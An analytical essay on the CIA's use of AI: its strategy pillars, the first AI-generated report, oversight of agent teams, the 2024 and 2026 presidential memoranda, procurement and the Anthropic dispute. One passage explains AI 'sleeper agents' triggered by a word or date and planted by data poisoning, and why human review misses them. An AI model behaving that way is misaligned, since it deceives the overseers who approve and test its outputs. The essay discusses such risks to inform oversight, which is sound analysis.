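Intelligence has always involved readers trusting work they can't check. In *AI and Expertise*, an essay in *Studies in Intelligence*, a counterintelligence analyst writing under the pseudonym Martin describes intelligence as delegation. Policymakers can't attend a foreign government's private meetings, so they delegate both the observing and the interpreting to an intelligence service.

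A president can't verify an analyst's reading of 3,000 reports, and relies on the analyst's training, record and colleagues' criticism. This weakens the objection that nobody can verify an AI summary of those reports. But the president can ask the analyst what would change her mind, and the analyst has a career to lose. Analysts also make different mistakes from one another. If a thousand officers use one model, they may all receive the same mistake, and their agreement will look like confirmation.

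In *Software-Defined Intelligence*, another essay in the journal, former senior CIA analyst Schlickenmaier argues that generative AI calls for a broad change in the craft and that without that change the intelligence community could become obsolete "before it knows it". Edmondson, who works for the Office of Naval Intelligence, is more worried about what speed does to analysts. In *Judgment Under Tempo*, also in the journal, he argues that platforms that reward speed and easy reading can gradually make deep understanding and restraint harder to sustain, and that the damage rarely shows up as an immediate error.

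Edmondson's worry is the more serious one for Raman's position, which depends on officers who can judge AI output. Analysts learn to notice when a report is missing partly by reading thousands of reports. If software does that reading from an analyst's first week, she may still review AI output ten years later but have much less to contribute.

### The first AI-generated report

According to Defense One, whose reporter covered the event, Ellis said in his April 2026 speech that the CIA had recently used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Other accounts differ on how much the AI did.

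Politico called the report the CIA's "first-ever autonomous intelligence report" in a story that Simple News Channel reposted as *CIA is trusting AI to help analyze* (2026). The Decoder, citing Politico, called it "fully autonomous". Eight days after the speech, Semafor wrote that AI had created the report "without human involvement", then added more cautiously that it "may be the first" of its kind. SCSP, which hosted the event, instead called the report "AI-assisted".

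None of these accounts quotes Ellis's exact words about the report. "Used AI to generate" is the safest version because it implies the least about what people did. "Without human involvement" can hardly be literally true, because someone must have set up the system, given it access to information and decided that the result counted as a report. Perhaps the software turned source material into finished text without a person drafting any of it. An officer may still have read every line before the report went out, which would satisfy Raman's rule, but it may also have gone out unread.

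The word "report" is unclear here because at the CIA it can mean either a finished assessment by analysts or a document that passes on what a source said. Politico presented the report as part of the CIA's analytic work. Legal Tech Monitor's *The Silent Revolution Scaling the CIA's AI Frontier* (2026), a blog post by someone who attended, called it a milestone for the Directorate of Operations, which runs the agency's spies. No other account confirms the blog post's claim. If the post is right, the AI may have written up raw information, which is a more limited task than analysis and might fall outside Directive 203, which covers analytic products.

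The CIA has not said what the report was about, which model produced it or whether the material was secret. It also hasn't said who reviewed the text, how much they changed or whether any policymaker received it. The report could have been a routine summary of foreign news or an experiment that stayed inside the agency. It shows the CIA was willing to let AI produce a whole report, but it isn't evidence that the agency has dropped human review.

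### Teams of agents

Ellis also forecast that within a decade the CIA would treat AI as an "autonomous mission partner", with officers managing teams of AI agents. Human approval of each step would then become impractical. If an officer runs ten agents and each takes 30 actions an hour, she has 12 seconds to consider each action, even if she does nothing else. The attendee writing for Legal Tech Monitor concluded that the agency was moving from a human in the loop to a human on the loop, though he did not attribute that phrase to Ellis.

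Ellis said the CIA would keep "human beings" as "the ones making key decisions". Ratcliffe likewise said in June that "only people can decide which path to follow", according to his published remarks. Both statements are consistent with Raman's, but it is unclear which decisions count as "key". An agent that chooses which reports to open, which leads to drop and which three options to present has made many small decisions before the officer makes the key one. If each of 20 steps has a 99% chance of being right and the errors are independent, the chance that all 20 are right is about 82%.

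A sensible version of Raman's "crucial step" would require an officer to approve actions that are hard to reverse, such as sending a message to a source, changing an official record or querying a restricted database. The officer could let the agents do the rest and inspect a sample of that work later. This would keep people in control of the most dangerous actions only if the agents reliably stop and ask when they should.

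At the Vanderbilt summit in April 2025, the conversation turned to artificial general intelligence, which The Washington Times described as future AI that surpasses human abilities. Padma Raghavan, the university's vice provost, asked whether such AI could act as a "sleeper agent", like the Russian spies who pass as ordinary suburban Americans in the television series *The Americans*. "We don't know," Raman replied. "That's why it's a known unknown."

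In AI, a sleeper agent would be a system that behaves well until a particular word, date or situation triggers different behaviour. An attacker might create one by poisoning its training data. Human review is a poor defence, because an officer could approve ten thousand good outputs and learn almost nothing about what the system does once triggered. Testers have the same problem if they don't know the trigger. Raman's answer was honest, but in the published account she offered no safeguard against this risk.

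## AI strategy, governance and staff training

Raman's first task as director of AI was to produce an AI strategy for the whole CIA. The agency's director co-signed it in July 2022. She described it at a conference in Virginia in February 2023, according to GovConWire's *CIA's Lakshmi Raman*. The strategy had three parts: AI as a subject for intelligence officers to study, AI as an aid to the CIA's missions, and the governance and evaluation of AI. She named the same three at Vanderbilt in April 2025, after ChatGPT had changed her field and a new president had taken office.

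### The fourth pillar

Raman announced a fourth pillar at a workshop in Washington run by GovCIO Media & Research. It covers direct support for analysis, intelligence collection, covert action and counterintelligence. Covert action means secret operations to influence events abroad, and the president has to order it. Counterintelligence means protecting the agency against foreign spies.

Raman announced the fourth pillar on 17 June 2025, two months after Vanderbilt and a week after the Amazon panel, in her latest public talk with a known date. GovCIO's report of the talk gives only the day of the week, a Tuesday, but the programme on GovCIO Media & Research's *AI Building Blocks* page lists her session, and GovEvents' *AI Building Blocks Workshop* gives the date of the event.

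It is unclear what the new pillar added, because Raman had said in 2023 that the original strategy already covered targeting, collection, analysis and operations. GovCIO describes the second pillar as improving the agency's "internal operations", so perhaps that pillar had come to mean mostly office work and Raman wanted a separate one for spying and analysis. Her examples of AI agents that month, help desks and forms, would fit this explanation. GovCIO's report gives no example of how AI would help with covert action.

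### AI as a subject of intelligence

The first pillar is about other countries' AI. In 2023 Raman named China, Iran and Russia as the main competitors and said AI made them more dangerous. She warned that cheaper technology was reaching "smaller foreign governments and non-governmental actors". Later that year she told a Politico conference that China's AI programmes were "growing every which way", according to Fox Business' *CIA official says China ‘growing every which way’ on artificial intelligence*.

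By April 2025 she was more specific, citing Stanford University's AI Index, a yearly survey of the field, and saying that "Chinese models have closed the quality gap". She said China also led in AI publications and patents. Publication and patent counts measure activity more than ability, so her remark about quality is more serious. Asked about threats, she listed cyberattacks, surveillance, disinformation and the use of AI in making drugs.

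In these talks, Raman relied largely on published evidence, as anyone in her job would have to. Her warnings therefore show what worried her, but not how much the CIA knows from secret sources.

The agency has put more effort into the subject since then. Ellis, the deputy director, said in April 2026 that it had doubled the number of its foreign intelligence reports on technology such as semiconductors and cloud computing, according to Government Executive, which gave no starting figure. In June, Ratcliffe said it would not be misplaced to call the most advanced AI models "akin to digital nuclear weapons".

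### The platform, the catalogue and AI for every officer

For the second pillar, Raman's office built its shared platform and catalogue to help the agency adopt AI, according to Vanderbilt University. The CIA has not described its platform, but with most such platforms, a team that has built a translation model, for example, uploads it once. The platform then runs the model, controls who may use it, records each request and lets other programs send it text. Without a platform, every team has to arrange all this itself, including the security approval.

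The catalogue also saves money by showing officers which tools their colleagues already have. An officer working on Africa, for example, may not know that colleagues working on Asia have a tool that reads scanned customs forms. Raman told the GovCIO workshop that without a chief AI officer, an organisation's use of AI could become fragmented, wasteful and less compliant with the rules.

A central platform also helps with governance because administrators can see which models are running and withdraw a faulty one everywhere at once. However, a single outage or break-in can affect everyone.

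Raman said the agency was now thinking beyond "democratization" to "commoditization". She used "democratization" to mean that data scientists and developers could get AI easily, and "commoditization" to mean AI that is "available all the time" for officers to use in their daily work.

For example, an analyst wants 500 foreign articles grouped by topic. In the first arrangement, she asks a data scientist, who finds a suitable model on the platform and runs it. In the second, she clicks a button in the program she is already using to read the articles. The AI coworkers that Ellis announced for all analytic platforms would be commoditization in this sense.

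The button is faster, but it removes a data scientist who might have noticed a problem, such as the model being poor at Arabic. The analyst may never have heard of the model.

### Buying models or building them

Raman said at Vanderbilt that the CIA is "not a research organization" and needs partners in universities and industry. That is a reason for the agency to buy general-purpose models and reserve its own specialists for work that no company sells.

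President Trump set a similar rule for all national security agencies in a memorandum he signed on 5 June 2026. Under the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), agencies should adapt commercial or open-source AI, but may use customised systems or develop their own where security or the mission makes a commercial product unsuitable.

A commercial language model is a sensible choice for summarising routine documents, because every large organisation needs such a tool and many companies compete to sell one. The CIA would probably have to build its own model to recognise one country's missile launchers, because few others would buy one and the photographs needed to train it may be secret.

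The agency can also install a commercial or open-source model on a classified network and train it further on CIA documents. This costs far less than training a model from scratch. But the model may then reproduce secrets from those documents in its answers, so it needs the same protection as they do, and engineers have to repeat the extra training when a better version comes out.

### Checks inside the agency

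In 2023 Raman said the third pillar, governance, was supposed to ensure that staff obtained data lawfully, respected people's rights and guarded against unwanted bias. She said they should also document each model's purpose and limitations, and that someone should be accountable for every change to it.

Two offices outside Raman's handle much of the law behind this list. The general counsel is the CIA's chief lawyer, and the Office of Privacy and Civil Liberties advises on protections for Americans' personal information. If an officer wanted to run a language model over a purchased dataset that included some Americans' phone locations, the lawyers would ask whether the CIA may hold and search the data for that purpose. The privacy office would ask who will see the results, how long the agency will keep them and what the model might infer about people who are not under investigation. How often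 either office has stopped an AI project is not public.

Trump's memorandum requires AI systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and defines each term. A news filter, for example, is reliable if it performs as required under given conditions, and robust if it still works well when reports arrive in an unfamiliar dialect. It is steerable if engineers can shape its internal behaviour towards chosen objectives, and controllable if staff can monitor and correct it.

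These definitions set no numerical threshold, so a filter that catches 70% of relevant items could pass as easily as one that catches 95%. The Pentagon and the director of national intelligence had until 3 October 2026 to submit standard testing methods to the White House.

### The presidential rules of 2024 and 2026

Before June 2026, the CIA's use of AI came under National Security Memorandum-25, which President Biden issued in October 2024, and its accompanying framework. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, summarised the framework in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). The table compares the framework with Trump's memorandum.

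| Subject | October 2024 framework | June 2026 memorandum |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden uses | Prohibited certain uses | Bars censoring free speech, embedding ideological bias, and unauthorised or unlawful surveillance |
| Riskier uses | Identified "high-impact" uses that needed extra scrutiny | Has no such category |
| Minimum precautions | Set out risk-management practices that agencies had to follow | Requires testing in general terms and leaves the detail to later policies |

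Trump's memorandum rescinds Biden's together with "associated guidance". That almost certainly includes the framework, which was published with Biden's memorandum, though Trump's doesn't name it. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the change as a shift from prioritizing cautious governance to prioritizing speed of adoption.

The CIA must still obey the Constitution and the privacy laws, which no memorandum can suspend, and its director is accountable for doing so. It must also test its AI systems, review its AI policies every year, and keep to the three bans in the table, though the ban on unlawful surveillance adds little to existing law. The analytic standards in Directive 203 are older than both memorandums and don't depend on either. It is less clear whether ODNI's separate directive on AI counts as "associated guidance".

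The memorandum required officials to issue a new governance policy for AI in national security systems by 3 September 2026. The policy was to match the rules for civilian agencies where appropriate, which could restore some of the lost precautions. A classified annex was due on the same date. More detailed rules may therefore already exist, but no public text of the policy has appeared.

### Whether outsiders can check the controls

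EPIC argues that Trump's memorandum pays "lip service" to civil liberties and gives agencies little guidance on how to protect them. It also objects to the memorandum's references to the privacy of "American citizens", since constitutional and privacy protections cover many noncitizens too. The memorandum can't remove those protections, but an officer who reads only the memorandum could misunderstand whom they cover.

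People outside the government also cannot find out whether the CIA follows its own rules, which was true of Raman's controls before 2026 as well. They don't know which systems the agency uses, so they can't ask for the test results, and someone whose data a model has searched will probably never learn of it. The 2026 memorandum doesn't make this any easier, because its annex is secret and the memorandum, like most such documents, creates no right that anyone can enforce in court.

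The government's official position is that responsibility runs through the chain of command. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) promises advanced AI for intelligence officers "while ensuring their responsible use". In his memorandum, Trump attributes public trust to an unbroken line of accountability from elected leaders down. Raman said at Vanderbilt that people stay involved so that AI "aligns with our mission, our laws and our intelligence community standards".

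Some secrecy is justified, because a list of the CIA's AI systems would help the people it spies on. Congress's intelligence committees can also see material that the public can't. But the people in the chain of command want the systems to succeed, so their word is weak evidence to anyone who already doubts them. The CIA could publish its testing rules, or the number of projects its lawyers have turned down, without naming any system.

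### Teaching officers to use AI

Raman wanted training for everyone from general staff to senior leaders. She told Federal News Network that officers needed training partly so they would notice when the quality of a model's output changes. At the GovCIO workshop she said the agency was teaching staff "how to partner and do human-machine teaming".

Senior leaders and analysts need different training. Analysts have to know when to check a summary against its sources. Senior managers may never open the tool, but they decide whether to buy it, how much time their staff get for checking and whether to believe the promised savings.

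Raman's team helped set up the CIA's AI Learning Center, which existed by February 2023, and the agency has added partnerships with universities. The course list and the number of officers trained are not public, and that number alone would not show how much training each officer received.

Trump's memorandum gave the director of national intelligence and the Pentagon until 3 October 2026 to develop a common AI curriculum for national security staff. The curriculum must cover how to use AI within the rules and what the newest systems can and can't do. Ratcliffe said in June that more officers would have to become as comfortable with computer code as with handling human sources.

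Training also has to make up for a shortage of specialists. Raman praised the CIA's data scientists, then added, "But boy, does the demand for their services exceed the supply." Many federal agencies struggle to compete with private companies for them. The memorandum directs agencies to use special hiring and pay powers, and it orders work on a reserve of outside AI experts for the government. If commoditization gives every officer AI tools before the CIA can hire enough specialists, officers without that expertise will have to catch most of the mistakes themselves.

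Sharing models lets more agencies benefit from the specialists' work. Raman mentioned an AI model exchange in the intelligence community, through which one agency can offer a model to the others. If another agency had a good Persian transcription model, the CIA could use it instead of building its own. The CIA would still have to test it, because a model that does well on news broadcasts may do badly on noisy phone calls.

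The 2026 memorandum orders several agencies to start joint exchanges of data and models, although Raman had described an existing exchange about two years earlier. Either the earlier exchange was limited, or the new ones are meant to include more of the government, such as the Department of Energy.

### Moving fast and buying faster

At Vanderbilt in April 2025, Raman urged agencies like hers to move "as aggressively and assertively as possible, but also with care". In his June 2026 speech, Ratcliffe said the CIA would take "smart risks, experiment, and course correct as we go". He added that a risk-free approach to new technology "doesn't exist".

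Raman and Ratcliffe both wanted to move quickly, and Raman never promised to remove all risk. They differ more on when to manage it. Under Raman's third pillar, much of that work happens before and during use, through documentation, testing and legal review. Ratcliffe emphasized correcting mistakes afterwards, and his speech did not mention privacy, civil liberties or the testing of AI models. He was addressing companies that sell technology, so the omission doesn't prove that the CIA has dropped these checks.

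Correcting course works well if mistakes are visible and reversible. If a new search tool returns poor results, officers complain and the agency replaces it. But no later correction can protect a source whose identity a tool has revealed to the wrong person. A sensible policy would let officers try the search tool quickly and hold back any tool that could expose a source until testers had finished with it.

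According to Ratcliffe, the old purchasing process took up to 24 months, plus at least nine for a security assessment. The goal now is to complete most acquisitions within six months. If that includes the security assessment, a 33-month process would shrink to six months, a cut of 82%.

Ratcliffe did not say whether it does. The CIA's February 2026 announcement of the new purchasing framework suggests so, because the agency promised to shorten the whole period from defining a need to receiving permission to operate the system. The framework also centralises supplier vetting, so companies do not have to be vetted separately for each part of the agency. A new Office of Corporate Partnerships gives companies a single point of contact.

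Ratcliffe's count of nearly 400 acquisitions in six months doesn't show how many met the six-month goal, since some may have begun long before. It could also include small software licences as well as large systems. He also did not say how thorough the faster security reviews are, which matters more for AI than for most software because a model can pass a security check and still give bad answers.

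The CIA's purchasing framework is four months older than Trump's June memorandum, so the agency had started making changes by itself. *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI* (Collins, 2026), however, presents the CIA's changes as a response to the memorandum.

### Relying on one company

Ellis said in April 2026 that the CIA "cannot allow the whims of a single company" to limit its use of AI and was looking to use several suppliers. He named no company, but most listeners would have thought of Anthropic, the maker of Claude. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In response, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon labelled the company a "supply chain risk", which shut it out of defence contracts.

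Using several suppliers protects the agency only if it can switch between them. Raman's platform should help, because officers can keep the same program while engineers change the model behind it. But each model makes different mistakes, so the agency has to repeat its tests after each switch. Instructions that work well with one model may also work badly with another.

The National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, has already faced this problem. Parts of it lost access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 model in June after the White House imposed limits (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*). A second supplier would have helped even though the government itself cut off access.

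Trump's memorandum requires agencies to make sure, through contracts or other means, that no supplier can disable an AI system they depend on or block its use. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that show a repeated "pattern of conduct" at odds with the policy, a point the law firm Crowell & Moring highlights in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026). Agency heads can grant exceptions of up to a year.

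The argument for this rule is that elected officials, not a company's managers, should decide how the country spies and fights. But a supplier's terms are one of the few limits on secret AI from outside the government. The rule could also undermine the aim of having several suppliers if it drives away companies that insist on such terms.

Anthropic sued in two courts, which have reached opposite results. In August 2026 Judge Rita Lin in California found that the Pentagon's action was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). Her order also covers the instruction to other federal agencies to cut ties with Anthropic, but the Pentagon can still choose another supplier, according to the newsletter Popular AI (2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*).

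On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. The majority said Claude's restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make it unreliable for military operations, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, wrote that the law was not aimed at "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

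On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026) argued on 20 November in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018.

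The Pentagon can exclude Anthropic for now. The CIA is not part of the Pentagon, and ABC News reported in September that Lin's ruling remained in effect, so the agency can apparently still use Anthropic's models, though it is not publicly known whether it does.
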